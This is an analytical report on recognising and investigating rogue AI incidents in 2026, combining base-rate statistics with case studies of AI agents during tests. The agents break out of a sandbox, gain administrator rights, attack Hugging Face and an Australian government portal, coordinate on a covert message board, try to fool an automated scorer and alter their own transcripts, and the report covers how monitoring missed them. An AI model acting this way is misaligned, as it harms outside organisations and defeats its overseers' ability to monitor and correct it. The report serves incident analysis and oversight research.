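Most victims don't know how many agents might encounter their systems, because the agents belong to somebody else. But they can ask whether an agent would have a reason to visit. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe several targets that hold something an agent might need for its task. These include PyPI, a public registry from which programmers download Python software; Hugging Face, where agents apparently expected to find the answers to a test; and public data providers, including a university library and an Australian health agency, that agents had failed to query in the normal way.

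The table uses invented numbers to show how much this could matter. Each organisation has had 10,000 suspicious logins, and an investigator finds evidence that is 100 times more likely if a rogue AI was responsible than if there was an ordinary explanation.

| Where the login happened | Past logins by a rogue AI, per 10,000 | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's payment server | 1 | 0.01% | 1% |
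| A package registry | 50 | 0.5% | 33% |
| A site holding answers to tests that AI developers use | 500 | 5% | 84% |

Given the same evidence, a rogue AI is very unlikely to have caused the incident at the bank but probably caused the one at the site with the answers. An investigator who applied a single base rate from all computer intrusions to both incidents would be badly wrong about at least one of them.

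But every incident belongs to many reference classes, and nothing in the incident settles which one to use. This is the reference class problem. The July intrusion was an attack on a technology company, on a company that hosts AI models, and on a site where agents expected to find answers to a test that a developer was running at the time. The narrowest description is the most relevant, but it may fit no earlier incident. If it fits only a few, the base rate is little better than a guess. For example, if a rogue AI had caused three of four earlier incidents, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 19% to 99%.

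A common compromise is to use the narrowest class for which there are enough reliable records. The investigator should define the class by features that make a rogue AI more or less likely, such as whether agents use the service, and preferably before she knows much about the incident. Otherwise she can easily keep narrowing the class until it gives the answer she expects. She can also start from a broad class and treat the incident's distinguishing feature as evidence. Suppose 5% of suspicious logins at sites holding test answers come from a rogue AI. If she starts from that 5%, she has already taken the test answers into account and can't use them again to raise the probability, as she could if she had started from the rate for all websites.

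If it is unclear which class is best, she can do the calculation with two or three of them. If they all give a probability high enough to justify saving the logs, she can save them without first choosing a class.

### Cases that never reach a register

A rogue AI incident enters a public register only if somebody notices it, traces it to an AI and discloses it. Suppose there are 100 such incidents, and people notice 40, trace 10 of those to an AI and disclose 5. The register then contains one in 20 of the incidents. Nobody knows the real proportions, but cases clearly go missing at every stage.

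AISI noticed its agents' conduct on 28 July, three days after it began, because a general security alarm picked up traffic through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test while it ran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had broken into three outside companies undetected. Anthropic later found a fourth case that its first search had missed. The registers may also leave out the worst conduct, since an agent that erased its logs would be much less likely to appear in METR's catalogue. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

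Tracing an incident to an AI can fail even when the victim notices something. According to the Associated Press, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website in July. The tip was marked as spam, an ordinary explanation, and became known as an AI incident only when Anthropic disclosed it in October. The research lab Transluce found failed attempts to hack a Canadian government archive in May and June. It attributed them to AI agents but could not confidently say whose agents they were.

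Disclosure is slow and often incomplete. IT Brew reports that in the incidents Manifold examined, the median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. A register is therefore always missing many of the latest cases. Only 24% of the incidents came with a full account of the root cause, and 12% with the exact model and version.

Some biases work in the other direction, making rogue AI incidents seem more common. Rogue agents have been news since July 2026, so a minor case may get attention that an ordinary break-in would not. Some lists mix simulations with real incidents. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a review that found 698 incidents of apparent scheming in more than 180,000 public transcripts, but points out that users can provoke strange behaviour and that clips often lack context. Companies also keep ordinary breaches quiet. Undercounting distorts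 the base rate only if it affects a larger share of one kind of incident than the other.

Inside a single organisation, the recorded base rate depends less on publicity and more on the investigators' own habits. Suppose a rogue AI causes 2% of a company's incidents, and its investigators recognise one in ten of those. They will record a base rate of 0.2%. If they use that figure as their prior, they will demand stronger evidence next time and may recognise only one in twenty, which lowers the recorded rate to 0.1%. Their records will then seem to give good statistical support for expecting an ordinary explanation, although the true rate is still 2%.

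### What a record of zero cases can show

Many organisations will have no recognised cases at all. Suppose investigators have completed 1,000 investigations and never concluded that a rogue AI was responsible. If the true share of such incidents is *p*, and the investigators would recognise every one, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰

If the share were 0.3%, the chance of a record of zero would be about 5%. A higher share would make that record even less likely, so statisticians call 0.3% the 95% upper bound. Dividing three by the number of investigations gives approximately this bound.

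If the investigators would recognise only one case in ten, the share they can detect is *p* ÷ 10, and the upper bound rises to about 3%. If they would recognise only one in 100, it rises to about 30%, and finding no cases is almost no evidence that the share is low. The calculation also assumes that the incidents are independent and come from the reference class that the investigators care about, so a thousand investigations at banks can't put a bound on the share at a package registry.

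To get a best estimate rather than an upper bound, one can simply start by treating every possible share of incidents caused by rogue AI as equally likely. After 1,000 investigations that find no case, the average estimate is about 0.1% if investigators recognise every case and about 1% if they recognise one in ten. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 would then raise the probability that a rogue AI caused the next incident from 0.1% to about 9%, or from 1% to about 50%. Someone who started with a more sceptical view would get lower figures but would still have to allow for missed cases.

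With 1,000 investigations and perfect recognition, the first recognised case raises the upper bound only from 0.3% to about 0.5%. More importantly, it shows investigators that the share is above zero.

Organisations can improve the estimate without waiting for more incidents by measuring how often they recognise a rogue AI. A company could reopen 100 randomly chosen closed investigations, with full access to its agents' logs. If the review would catch every case and finds none, the upper bound on the share of incidents caused by a rogue AI is about 3%. Finding none in 1,000 investigations that would catch only one case in ten gives the same bound. The company could also stage incidents with a test agent and see how many its investigators identify. AISI has begun to re-examine its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

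Five models in AISI's test took no unsanctioned actions in their 44 runs. By the same arithmetic, their true rate could still be nearly 7%, even if the runs were independent and equally risky.

### Are people still the main threat?

Some security specialists think the attention given to rogue AI distracts from human attackers. Part of their case dates from before July 2026. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, which CSIS published that spring, described autonomous AI attacks as "largely aspirational" and human operators as central. Its main example was the breach of nine Mexican government agencies, in which one person used AI tools to work much faster but directed every stage. Attackers also often log in with somebody's valid password. The article cites findings that 82% of intrusions detected in 2025 used no malware, and that weaknesses in identity checks played a part in almost 90% of the cases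 that the security company Palo Alto Networks investigated.

The July incidents made the claim about autonomous attacks out of date, because OpenAI's agents carried out a real intrusion with nobody directing it. The incidents did not disprove the claim that people are behind most attacks. In the article that CTV News carried after the incidents, Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said that "AI is just the tool" and that humans were the ones to watch. The IBM estimate in the same article covers a period that ended in March, so it can't show whether anything changed in July.

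Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike argued in the same article that the incidents happened under specific test conditions, while people were monitoring the models. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reported in August that experts blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments, and described the models as trying to finish their tests "rather than going completely rogue". This is a good reason not to expect the same conduct from an ordinary chatbot. It is less reassuring for other companies, because a test that reaches their servers is a real intrusion. The monitoring also failed to catch Anthropic's models in time. METR believes that most of the 24 incidents it took from public documents happened in real use, though many were much less serious than a break-in.

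More recent evidence also points to people as the cause of incidents involving AI. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes a November warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre about attackers who use AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses across many organisations in quick succession. The attackers used common tools against familiar weaknesses, but could work more quickly, persistently and cheaply than before. If such attacks become more common, investigators will find traces of AI agents in more incidents, but the share of those incidents caused by a rogue AI could still fall.

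## What happens when a real AI action gets an ordinary explanation?

Investigators can miss a rogue AI in three ways. They may not know that an AI acted, they may know but think it unimportant, or the people who know may not tell anyone who could act. All three happened at OpenAI between May and July 2026, at different times and among different people. By late June, the company's security responders knew that some strange network activity came from agents in one of OpenAI's own tests, and they let the test continue. Staff had not begun by mistaking the agents for a human hacker.

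### What OpenAI knew before the intrusion

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a given flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the most its models could do. The agents were allowed to fetch software from an internal server called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another on this server in May, which nobody had intended. In a note of 12 May, an agent asked whether any other agent had a missing file. By 26 May, agents had also used the server to reach the internet.

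At about that time, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using this message board and agents going online when they were not allowed to. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, therefore dated the company's knowledge to late May. That is fair for this one team, which clearly knew that the actor was an AI. What went wrong next is less clear. The team may have thought the matter minor, or it may have raised it with people who did nothing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report gives essentially none of its employees' reasoning, and this is one place where that reasoning is needed.

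The failure of 27 June is easier to identify. A monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which are open. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. They had correctly identified the actor and much of what had happened, but they misjudged how serious it was. The day before, agents had gained administrator rights over the server and created accounts for themselves, and they kept running their own commands there until 4 July.

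One plausible reason for the mistake is that ExploitGym is a hacking test. An agent attacking its assigned target might well scan a network, so a port sweep is weak evidence that the agent is looking for a way out. The message board was a better clue, because OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation.

Late on 4 July, the agents used the server so heavily that it stopped working. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorised account and other signs that an intruder had gained administrator access. OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. On 6 July, it reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, and on 7 July it restarted its hacking tests.

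This was a competent response to a security flaw, and preserving the storage was right. But on-call responders had found the message board eight days earlier, and the news had not reached the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents, who also did not yet understand why communication between agents mattered. OpenAI repaired the server without dealing with what had made the agents attack it. On 8 July, one day after the restart, agents reached the internet again, and later that day they set up a new message board by a different method.

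### How the two companies found that they had the same incident

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

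Hugging Face quickly recognised that it was dealing with AI. It used its own AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused the work because their safety filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one, so it used a freely downloadable model instead. When Hugging Face published its statement on 16 July, it still did not know which model the attacking agents ran on, and it described "the attacker" as somebody who had chosen that model. It also reported the incident to law enforcement agencies.

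Hugging Face had identified the AI agents but assumed a person was directing them. The assumption did little harm at that stage, because the company closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, which were the right steps whoever was responsible. But it could not stop the agents at their source, and it had no reason to warn OpenAI that one of its tests was out of control.

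On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. (Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* lists this under 16 July, but OpenAI's own report gives the later date.) This is the clearest example of not knowing the actor, because OpenAI was asking whether it had been affected by an attack that its own agents had carried out.

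By 19 July, different people at OpenAI had seen its agents go online without permission, organise themselves on a message board and take over a server. Hugging Face had publicly described a swarm of agents that seemed to be built on software for security research. That day, an alert about a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems led the company back to ExploitGym, but it still saw no sign of a connection with Hugging Face. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have taken much longer to find out what they had done elsewhere.

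The two companies made the link on 20 July, when they matched the credentials, storage account and server name from their separate investigations. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day. For at least a week, neither company had known who had acted, but once they compared the evidence, they settled the question within hours.

### Why the agents did it

The cause took longer to establish, and the companies' first explanation was probably incomplete. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later timeline in which Hugging Face explains the intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test, made after the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the reference solutions. OpenAI likewise wrote that its agents were looking for solutions online.

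Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in late July and August examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. They concluded that the agents went to Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers for any of their tasks, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

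The difference affects the remedy. If the agents were trying to get the answers, protecting them better might be enough. If they were trying to fool a scorer because they had no honest way to pass, OpenAI also has to look at the tasks, many of which were probably impossible. There were 198 tasks, out of ExploitGym's 898, that no model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198.

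Some people doubted that the AI had gone "rogue". In WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), an Associated Press story, Hannes Cools of the University of Amsterdam argued that the AI had followed the instructions in its prompt, that people had decided to switch off the safeguards, and that OpenAI's account drew some criticism away from the company. He is right about the safeguards. But METR found in the transcripts that some agents joined the attack while recognising that it was outside their assigned task, which counts against his claim that the AI followed instructions.

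METR's review has limits. It did not cover how OpenAI had investigated the incident, or the earlier episodes in training, so it does not evaluate the decision of 27 June. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the text, although METR stated that, except where noted, the removals took out nothing important to its conclusions. The researchers also admitted that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in had influenced some of their drafting choices, but they stood by their findings.

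### Anthropic's second explanation

In response to OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records in what Clearwater (2026), a security company, describes as a "large-scale retrospective review". Clearwater dates the results to 30 July. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the break-ins at three outside companies involved three models and happened during badly configured tests going back to April.

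Anthropic's first explanation was operational failure, based partly on the models' statements that they were in a simulation. If a model honestly believes its target is part of an exercise, it has made a mistake, but the people who connected the exercise to the real internet are more at fault. After Anthropic decided in September that the models' reasoning was biased, their claim to be in a simulation became a much weaker excuse.

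The two explanations are partly compatible. A badly configured test explains how an agent could reach a real company, but not why the agent attacked or whether it would have stopped if it had known the company was real. When Anthropic reviewed the British government test, telling Mythos 5 that its targets were real did little to stop it.

Anthropic's interests favoured its first explanation in one respect. The company sells these models, and a fault in a test setup can be fixed in days without worrying any customer, whereas a fault in how the model behaves concerns everyone who uses it and may require more training. But this does not show that the explanation was insincere. Anthropic disclosed break-ins that it had found by its own search, gave a reason that others could examine, and later adopted a less flattering account. A developer's interests can also favour blaming the model if the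 alternative is admitting that its staff were careless, which was roughly Cools's complaint about OpenAI. A company's interests are a good reason to ask for an outside check, but an investigator cannot infer from them which account is true.

OpenAI's August report may also be too reassuring in describing the Hugging Face incident as an "outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That exact combination may be rare, but two weeks before the report was published, OpenAI's security team had already documented a break-in by an agent that had no hacking task.

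### The Medicare portal

That agent was researching public medical spending in Australia as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, dates the incident to early on 19 June in Australia, or 18 June in the United States. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, said that the portal had been blocking the agent and that the agent had found a way around the blocks.

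The affected agency initially had no theory about who was responsible because it did not know about the break-in. An OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website five weeks before the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) published advice, in late July, about the attack on Hugging Face. The advice pointed out that OpenAI's test, with safeguards off, did not reflect normal conditions. When it was published, neither the Australian government nor OpenAI's security team seems to have known about the website break-in.

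OpenAI found the breach by 12 August, in a review it had started because of Hugging Face. It told Services Australia on 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave the same reason to a parliamentary inquiry in October but conceded that it would have been better to share partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

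The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first dealt with it almost 36 hours later. It stated that an OpenAI model had got into the server, so the actor was known from then on. But OpenAI had presented the matter as a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia handled it as one. Its staff first described it as a potential vulnerability, then on 15 September confirmed the flaw, rated the impact as low and took the portal offline.

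The low rating was a defensible description of the damage to the portal, but a poor guide to who needed to know about the incident, because an agent that breaks into a statistics site to answer a research question may do the same elsewhere. Australia's AI Safety Institute, the body best placed to ask why the agent did this, heard about it only on 19 September. The agency's head of information security said the initial work was to verify the breach, repair the damage and search for further intrusions. Those are sensible priorities for a cyber incident, but none of them required anyone to explain why the agent broke in.

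The first public account of the breach also understated its extent. When the government revealed the breach on 24 September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the agent's contacts with three other sites appeared "entirely normal". By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites.

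Albanese had promised that the investigation would examine why government systems failed to detect the breach, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported. The public still has no official answer. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not release its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). One recommendation is to consider making it compulsory to report AI safety incidents within a fixed time, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that reporting is not yet compulsory.

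HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Australian Federal Police had not opened a case either, because nobody had formally reported a crime. This is an ordinary administrative reason, so the lack of a case is not a finding that no crime took place.

### How long recognition took

Late disclosure can look like late recognition from outside, but the two have different causes. The table separates them.

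| Case | Agents acted | Somebody noticed | Somebody identified the AI | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package server | May to July | Late May | Late May (one team); 27 June (security responders) | August, to the public |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Week of 13 July | By 16 July as AI agents; 20 July as OpenAI's | 16 July (the intrusion); 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| Anthropic's first three cases | From April | Late July | Late July | 30 July, to the public |
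| Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | By 12 August | 10 September, to the agency; 24 September, to the public |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI emailed the agency 83 days after the break-in. For up to 54 of those days, nobody had recognised what had happened. OpenAI knew for the other 29 but did not tell the agency. A better detector might have shortened the first period, but OpenAI could have shortened the second simply by deciding to write sooner. Manifold's median delay of 70 days across its incidents includes both kinds of delay, so it does not measure how long people took to recognise an AI.

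Nearly all of Anthropic's delay came from failing to recognise what had happened. Its models' earliest break-in went unnoticed for about three months, until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. Anthropic made its own disclosure within nine days of OpenAI's. With OpenAI's package server, most of the delay came after detection. One team noticed the agents almost at once, but OpenAI didn't cut its research agents off from the server until 20 July, 55 days after the agents had first used it to reach the internet.

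People can also be slow to recognize an incident, even if they respond quickly once they do. AISI contained its own agents within about an hour of discovering what they were doing, but the agents had already been doing it for three days.

### What a miss costs

The most obvious harm is that the agent keeps its access and tries again, so a small daily risk can become a large one when nobody is looking for it. In an invented example, a faulty test has a 5% chance each day of leading to a serious break-in, and the days are independent. The risk is 5% if somebody stops the test after one day, about 30% after a week, and about 94% after 54 days, which is how long the Medicare breach may have gone unrecognised.

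Access can also outlast the agent that gained it. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package server. With these, they regained administrator access and took control of a larger part of OpenAI's research systems. The next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Stopping one run would not have been enough, because the next run could use what it had left behind.

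If a company misses an AI's action, training may reinforce it, a risk with no equivalent in an ordinary burglary. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had been in training while the first message board was open. OpenAI's later review found that agents had sometimes earned rewards by probing systems they were not meant to touch, and that this became more common during one of the training runs behind the model. Sharing unauthorised data with other agents also rose sharply. A company that blames such conduct on a faulty server may repair the server but keep training the model to probe for weaknesses.

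The uncorrected cause was just as important on 5 July. In terms of METR's three headings of means, motive and opportunity, OpenAI's repair removed one opportunity, but the agents still had the means to find another, and those with impossible tasks still had a motive. The ExploitGym paper had suggested that some of its tasks might be impossible, so this cause could at least have been discovered before the restart.

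Evidence also gets harder to recover. Hugging Face's later reconstruction, as quoted by skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions "that we were able to recover", partly from the logs of a sandbox that the agents had used. METR warned that its data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity, and some agents had altered parts of their own transcripts. Searching old records is expensive too. By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review goes back to November 2025.

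Other organisations' incidents may stay hidden too. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach because the same attack had prompted it to search. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents in which its agents had done something unintended. If the two companies had not matched their evidence on 20 July, some of those organisations would probably still have an ordinary explanation for their incident, or none. These searches might have started several weeks earlier if OpenAI had understood how serious the June alert was. Nobody can show that they would have, and the Medicare agent had already acted by then.

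Much of this harm fell on people who hadn't made any of the decisions. Hugging Face had to rebuild its systems, and at least one of its users lost a private file to an agent.

### Would anyone have seen it at the time?

The obvious objection is that this history picks out the signals that turned out to matter. People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was (hindsight bias). On 27 June, nobody knew that the agents would attack Hugging Face two weeks later. The responders saw a port sweep during a hacking test. Suppose they link 100 such alerts to tests every year, and one comes before a serious break-in (again, invented numbers). Someone who lets every run continue will be right 99 times.

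Within days, news reports had begun to simplify the story. In late July, the Associated Press reported that Hugging Face had suspected an AI agent "autonomously acting on its own". The statement of 16 July also describes an autonomous agent, but one that belonged to an attacker. Readers of the Associated Press story could easily think that Hugging Face had suspected a rogue AI from the start.

The objection is strong against anyone who says that staff on 27 June should have foreseen the intrusion. It is weaker against the narrower criticism that they already knew the agents were breaking the test's limits, because knowing that took no foresight. It is weak against criticism of the decision to restart on 7 July. By then responders had found an unauthorised administrator on a server that agents used, and OpenAI considered this serious enough to take the server down. The message board should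 also have been in the evidence that leaders considered, and saying so doesn't rely on hindsight, because OpenAI's own responders had already found it.

The contact of 17 July is harder to judge. OpenAI had closed the known hole eleven days earlier, and Hugging Face's statement had suggested a human attacker. Few people would have thought it likely that OpenAI's agents were responsible. But OpenAI could easily have checked by searching its agents' traffic for connections to Hugging Face during the days of the attack, and even a probability of a few per cent would have justified the search.

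OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also claims that its present monitoring, in which one AI system reads the reasoning and actions of others, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may be true, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this attack, so catching it is an easy test. The claim would be more convincing if OpenAI also reported how often the same monitor raises an alarm over harmless runs.

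To judge the June decision more fairly, OpenAI could mix the June alert with a hundred others from hacking tests that ended harmlessly, remove the dates, and ask experienced responders from outside the company which runs they would stop. If nearly all of them would have let the June run continue, the fault lay in the guidance responders work from, not in the judgement of whoever was on call.

OpenAI has since changed that guidance. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, somebody would have to show that it was safe to continue, and they would not have to guess what the agents would do two weeks later.

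## What harm comes from blaming AI wrongly?

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts will sometimes stop harmless work, which does little harm if the work resumes the same afternoon. A false alarm does far more harm when people act on it for weeks or announce it publicly. The reaction may do more damage than the incident, the people responsible may escape blame, and the public may ignore the next warning. Much of the research on these harms concerns tornado warnings, alarms in vehicles and invented stories about a bank hack, so applying it to AI incidents takes some care.

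### Panic and overreaction

If managers at the booking company blame the storage agent for a thief's work, the thief keeps his access, and overreacting would do more harm. The managers might close the site for a week, tell customers that a rogue AI has their records, and switch off every AI agent they run, including any that the investigators need. Hugging Face could investigate the July intrusion quickly only because it had its own AI agents to help.

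False alarms can be costly even when people respond sensibly rather than panic. About 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, *Cry Wolf Effect?*, 2019). The economists Simmons and Sutter have estimated that the time Americans spend sheltering from tornadoes is worth $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion a year. If people shelter for about as long after a false warning as after a true one, roughly three quarters of that time is spent sheltering from tornadoes that never arrive.

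Hasty reactions can themselves be dangerous. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, cite research that links frequent false collision warnings in cars to abrupt, unwarranted reactions and more driving errors. A driver who brakes hard for no reason may cause a crash. In the RAND exercise, officials who turned to China for help against a rogue AI would have been planning their defence with the attacker if China had carried out the attack.

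It is less clear how frightened people would be. Lim and colleagues asked residents of the south-eastern United States how they felt during a tornado warning and after one that proved false. Residents reported much more relief and gratitude after the false alarm, much less fear, and about as much anger. But nobody is wrongly accused when a tornado fails to appear. When somebody wrongly blames an AI, its developer and operator may lose customers, and a correction may not bring them back.

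The hostile posts on the AI agents' forum are good evidence that a doubtful claim about AI can spread quickly. The attention they drew doesn't show that readers panicked, since many may simply have found the posts entertaining.

### Who escapes blame

The statement "the AI did it" can be true and still mislead people, because somebody gave the agent its task and its access. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that humans had built the environment, granted the access and set the tasks before the July attack on Hugging Face. They separate blame and legal liability from responsibility for preventing the next incident, and they divide that responsibility among developers, testing partners, operators and platforms. On this view, a manager at the booking company who didn't order the logins may still be responsible for removing the password from the file.

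Carro and Lagnado ran five experiments on how ordinary people assign responsibility in such cases. Nearly 700 people in Britain and the United States read a short story in which hacking cost a bank and its clients millions of dollars. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it had caused the loss, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also judged how likely the loss would have been without that party. The ratings were separate, so a participant who blamed the AI more did not have to blame the human less.

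In the basic story, a user asks an AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to hack bank accounts. Carro and Lagnado varied who made which decision. In one version the user orders the hacking, and in another the AI itself decides that money would increase its influence. In two more, the AI gives the instruction and a human does the hacking. The table shows the average ratings.

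| Story | Human as cause | AI as cause | Blame for human | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the AI to hack | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders a human to hack | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

Using an AI did little to protect an attacker who had demonstrably ordered the hacking, since participants gave him 87 points of blame. They gave 50 to a user who had asked the AI only for money. That difference of about 37 points depends entirely on what the user told the AI, so a criminal who can delete or forge his instructions could get the same reduction without deserving it. Investigators should secure the record of an agent's instructions early, because a guilty operator has more reason to destroy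 it than almost any other record.

Operators can also benefit when there are more parties to blame. In their fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer, who had either released the system after tests showed it could attack banks or skipped the tests. Ratings of the AI hardly changed, but ratings of the user fell, most clearly where he had asked only for money, even though this version added that he had left the AI unsupervised.

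In the fifth experiment, participants read a description of the AI as two components: a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user who had asked only for money acted exactly as before, but his average rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25, and his blame from 50 to 28. The two groups came from separate experiments, and the later group was on average about eight years older, so the description may not explain the whole difference. Even so, an operator's lawyer might help her client considerably just by explaining the software in more detail.

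A vendor gets less protection from blaming the AI. When the AI had chosen to hack, participants rated the developer and the AI as causing the loss about equally. This counts against the fear of a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is answerable for what autonomous systems do. But a vendor could still gain by presenting the incident as misuse. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants blamed the user more than a developer who knew the system could attack banks.

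An important limit of these results is that each story presented its facts as confirmed by investigators, whereas a dishonest operator would use the excuse most when the facts were in doubt. The experiments also covered only one kind of crime and recorded what people said, not what they would do on a jury. Carro and Lagnado argue that common sense often shapes legal judgements about causes, but a court would also have to apply rules of evidence and liability.

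The opposite error is to blame a person for what a system did. The table suggests that the person would be judged more harshly than the system would have been. Participants gave 74 points of blame to an AI that chose to hack the bank and 94 to a human who made the same choice. Unlike an AI system, a wrongly accused employee can also lose their job or go to prison.

Ordinary software has already led to this error on a large scale. Between 1999 and 2015, the British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches because money seemed to be missing from their accounts, which came from Horizon, a computer system that later proved faulty. No AI agent was involved, but an agent using somebody else's password could leave an equally misleading record. In the booking company's case, the engineer's name is in the log, but he has a good alibi because he was on holiday. A colleague who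 had been working alone that weekend would have found it much harder to prove their innocence.

### Do people ignore warnings after false alarms?

The loss of response to later warnings after earlier ones proved false is called the cry-wolf effect, after the fable. Tornado warnings are a good place to look for it because the US National Weather Service records which of them prove false. Researchers use the false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that prove false. (Axelsson's false alarm rate is a share of harmless events, not of alarms.)

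Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes in the United States between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where more of the warnings had been false, even after allowing for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in the false alarm ratio, a fairly typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29% and expected injuries by 14 to 32%. The most likely explanation is that people ignored warnings, but the study had no data on who had taken shelter.

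For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues surveyed 804 people within a month of 17 severe weather events. They estimated that if the local false alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that somebody took any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower. A 39% reduction in the odds would lower an even chance of sheltering to about 38%.

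The people who responded less did not seem to know that they had received more false alarms. About 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at one of the two lowest points on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. How frequent people thought false alarms were did not predict how they responded to warnings. People may learn from experience without keeping count, or areas with more false alarms may have differed in some way that the survey did not measure. Trainor and colleagues urged caution about the result, and only about 11% of the households they tried to reach took part.

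Four surveys of about 4,000 people in 2016 led Lim and colleagues to a different conclusion. The actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action. People who believed that false alarms were more frequent were slightly more likely to have acted, with odds about 8% higher for each ten points on the scale. This may be because people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take more precautions.

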